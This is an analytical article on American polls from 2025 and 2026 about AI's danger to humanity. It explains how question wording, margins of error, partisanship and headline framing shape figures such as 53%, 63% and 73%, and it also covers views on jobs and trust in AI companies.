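Between October 2025 and September 2026, three pollsters asked American adults about the danger AI poses to humanity and got headline figures of 53%, 63% and 73%, in that order. Each pollster asked a different question, so the figures are not evidence that alarm rose.

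In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, asking them how likely they considered several predictions about AI. According to Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

Politico hired Public First, a London firm, to survey 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63% (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

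In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% would tell YouGov that it was unlikely, might well tell Public First that the risk was moderate or even significant, and would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned. Her opinion would be the same each time, but she would then count as a no in the first poll and a yes in the other two.

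Two more polls show how far the figure can move.

| Poll | When | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | AI destroying humanity is somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument (registered voters) | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
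| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The second row comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the last from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carried the ABC News report. The Argument and YouGov both asked about likelihood, yet one figure is about half the other. Registered voters differ from other adults, but hardly by that much. YouGov's list of bold predictions may have encouraged people to agree with each one, since 60% also thought it likely that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change.

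The polls' results are closer together for the strongest answers. Without the middle option, "moderate", the Politico figure falls from 63% to 37%, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned and the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. About a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously that autumn. The agreement may be partly luck, because "significant", "high" and "very concerned" don't mean the same thing.

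Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to a Ukrainian report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (People want to slow AI development), between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. An average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries must average about 11%. Wording can't explain the difference unless the translations changed the question's meaning.

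Wording also affects what people seem to want done. When Politico offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's supporters of a pause would presumably have preferred a slowdown if offered one. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

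Overall opinions of AI vary between polls in much the same way. An NBC News poll in late winter found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). But in June, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% agreed that AI in science and technology makes life better, and 35% that it makes life worse. The wording may explain some of the difference, since "science and technology" may make people think of medical research and "costs" may make them think of electricity bills.

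### Before and after 8 September

To measure change, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same words. Quinnipiac did this with one question, asking both before and after Coxon's resignation whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in the poll released at the end of September. Quinnipiac describes the last result as little changed.

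The margin of error for a change between two polls is about

$$1.96\sqrt{d\left(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}\right)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people polled. The design effect, $d$, accounts for the precision lost when pollsters weight a sample to match the population.

Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people in September, according to the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. If the March sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change between the two polls is 4 points with no design effect, or about 5 points with a design effect of 1.67, the value in one of the AI surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania. With the larger margin, the true change could be anything from a fall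 of about seven points to a rise of about three.

That rules out a rise close to the 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, opinion of AI worsened most before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. Gallup (2026), published before he resigned, also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The public was already turning against AI when the September warnings came.

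They may still have changed opinions that Quinnipiac's question doesn't measure. Someone can become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm her daily life. The question in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better suited to detecting that fear. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to have this worry, at 42% and 45%. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

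All of the increase is among liberals, so a general wave of frightening news is a poor explanation unless it reached or persuaded only them. Trump's support for the industry and the difference between liberal and conservative outlets are both plausible causes. But the two surveys are three years apart, and that period also included ChatGPT's spread into offices and schools, a presidential election and the fights over data centres.

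Other polls differ on how partisan AI has become. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had earlier been struck by the "relative lack of partisan polarization". It based this on a 65-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether Kamala Harris would handle AI regulation better than Trump. That gap was still large, but smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

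YouGov published two more articles with headlines about rising worry that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. According to the summary of the American article, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. These figures are from a single date, so they can't show how much of any rise happened after 8 September.

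The Annenberg centre is best placed to find out. It surveyed a panel of Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, repeating some questions and retaining 93% of the panel. Following the same people avoids the chance differences between separate samples. Both waves came before Coxon resigned, so a third with the same questions would show whose opinions had changed since.

### Coverage or events

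If Quinnipiac had found a ten-point jump in September, the poll could not have shown whether hysterical headlines caused it, as a critic of the press would claim, or whether people had reacted sensibly to the events reported, as an editor would reply, because the events and the coverage came at the same time. Within about a week, Coxon resigned, the heads of three AI companies backed a slower pace, and the president dismissed the fears.

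Hardly anyone saw these events firsthand; most people learned of them from journalists or social media. It is therefore more useful to ask whether calmer or fuller coverage of the same events would have left people with different opinions than to ask what effect the events would have had with no coverage. CBS and ABC viewers heard different versions of the story on the same evening, but they had chosen their network, and that choice may reflect the opinions a researcher wants to explain.

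People's own experience with AI can also make them warier of it. In the first months of 2026, 22% of Americans used or interacted with AI almost every day, according to an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing a medical fact in August may have become warier in September without reading anything about extinction.

Coverage certainly reached people. In the same survey, 78% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. Yet it had done little by early summer to make AI a political priority, which is what agenda-setting would predict. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name it, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues, compared with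 about 5% of everyone else. (These are rounded figures, and the true gap could be somewhat larger or could vanish.)

The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong, since voters could pick only two issues and may have put rent and health care first. Some people also feel helpless. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver, about AI, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

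AI rose in rankings of Americans' fears before it rose in rankings of their priorities. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year what frightens them, and AI entered the top ten for the first time in its spring 2026 survey. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that corrupt officials ranked first, as usual, while AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

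The danger that dominated September's news was the one Coxon had warned about, superintelligence that its makers could not control. But when Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Cybernews' panel of researchers also put malicious use first. There is no earlier answer to Quinnipiac's question, so the poll can't show whether the 33% had grown.

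### Jobs

Opinion on AI and work has a clearer trend. The first three rows come from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The last row, reported by TechSpot, covers only employed people.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will decrease the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| AI will increase it | 13% | 7% |
| AI will not make much difference | 24% | 18% |
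| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |

People expect AI to eliminate jobs, but mostly other people's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in its headline that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. A year later Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. The gap between expecting fewer jobs overall and worrying about one's own has widened from 35 to 40 percentage points, although worry about one's own job has grown faster in proportion. Chapman's ranking of fears shows the same pattern, with AI's effect on the whole economy well above AI replacing people at work.

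AI experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on work. In April 2025 Pew Research Center published a comparison of American adults and AI experts, based on surveys from the second half of 2024. In the surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of the experts. The gap was much wider on how AI would affect the way people do their jobs, with 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expecting a positive effect.

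The experts may know better what the tools can do, but they also earn their living from AI, much like the invested sources reporters quote. The experts and the public can both be right, because a tool can improve the work of people who keep their jobs while employers need fewer workers.

Pew also asked workers who used chatbots in their jobs how helpful the tools were. About 40% found them extremely or very helpful for working faster, and 29% said the same about improving the quality of their work. The survey dates from late 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. It also didn't measure whether workers who felt faster produced more.

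Enhancement framing presents AI as a tool that will help people and won't replace them. The polls suggest that many people partly accept the first claim. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, though 57% said it was bad for society. Far fewer believe the second claim when it concerns the country as a whole. The combined share who expected AI to add jobs or make little difference fell from 37% to 25% in a year when companies launched many AI assistants.

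People often judge their own circumstances more favorably than the nation's, as polls on crime and the economy regularly show, so the gap between "me" and "everyone else" would probably exist even without the companies' messages. The experiment with managers also found that a video about productivity barely changed opinion.

Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have improved the country's overall opinion of it. Chapman found that heavy users of AI worry about it less, though David Brancaccio of Marketplace couldn't tell whether familiarity had reassured them or people who already liked AI used it more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports that use of AI rose while opinions of it worsened. If familiarity does reassure people, something else outweighed that effect that year.

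*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story on the AP's poll with the research centre NORC, reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, about as many want high priority for protecting workers, and roughly half want it for promoting innovation. By this measure, concern about jobs doesn't compete with concern about losing control, which fits the finding that extinction stories don't reduce worry about present harms.

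### Trust in AI companies and in the news

In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the AI industry would mainly benefit AI companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. In September, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

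Yet in Politico's poll, about half said that AI leaders who warn of human deaths believe their own warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing. If the two samples held similar opinions, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. Holding both views is reasonable, since a company's warning about its own product is easier to believe than its praise. Politico didn't ask whether the warnings helped the companies, as critics such as Karl Bode allege.

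Trust in news about AI is harder to measure, because pollsters often ask about something similar instead. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said they could trust information generated by AI hardly ever or only some of the time. That question measures trust in chatbots' answers, not in journalism about AI. The answers about sincerity are at best indirect evidence of trust in the news. Half the respondents thought the leaders' warnings were sincere, and people had heard those warnings mostly through the media.

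### When the poll becomes the story

News organisations paid for many of these polls, so they chose the questions and dates and reported the results. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)). Fieldwork for Politico's poll began three days later. Pollsters took the topic from the news, and their results gave newspapers another reason to write about extinction.

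As other outlets retold Politico's result, its wording grew stronger.

| Outlet | Date | What the headline claims about Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | 16 September | A majority see a risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Common Dreams | 16 September | 63% fear that AI could end humanity |
| Kommersant | September | 63% believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse |
| Futurism | 18 September | The majority are now terrified of AI |

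The first headline is accurate, although the line below it rounds 63% up to two-thirds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents an estimate of risk as fear, but a person can consider a risk moderate without fearing it. The Russian daily Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* at least lists the three answers below the headline.

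Landymore's (2026) Futurism article, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went furthest beyond the poll's findings. The word "now" also implies a change, which one poll with no earlier wave can't show. The conservative site Blaze Media (2026) stressed how similar Trump and Harris voters' views were. It said the results by age and gender were unknown, although The Express Tribune had reported the day before that people were concerned across age groups and genders.

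International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also reported concern as fear. Quinnipiac's pollsters had asked about concern, and nearly half of the 73% who expressed it were "somewhat concerned." In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described the rise from 44% to 55% as an 11% increase. The rise was 11 percentage points, or a quarter, so the error understated it.

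Campaign groups also commission polls, partly because reporters will write about them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which wants AI regulated, announced in *New Polling* that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% favoured no regulation. Few people would say they were against guardrails, so the wording is suspect. But Quinnipiac got a similar result with a question that mentioned a drawback. Some 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The institute's figure is probably close to right, but Quinnipiac's is the better one for reporters to quote.

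Readers of these stories also learn what other people think. Someone who reads that most Americans are terrified may decide that she should worry too, or that the country is overreacting. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read either Politico's result in its original words or Futurism's headline, then asking everyone the same question about risk.
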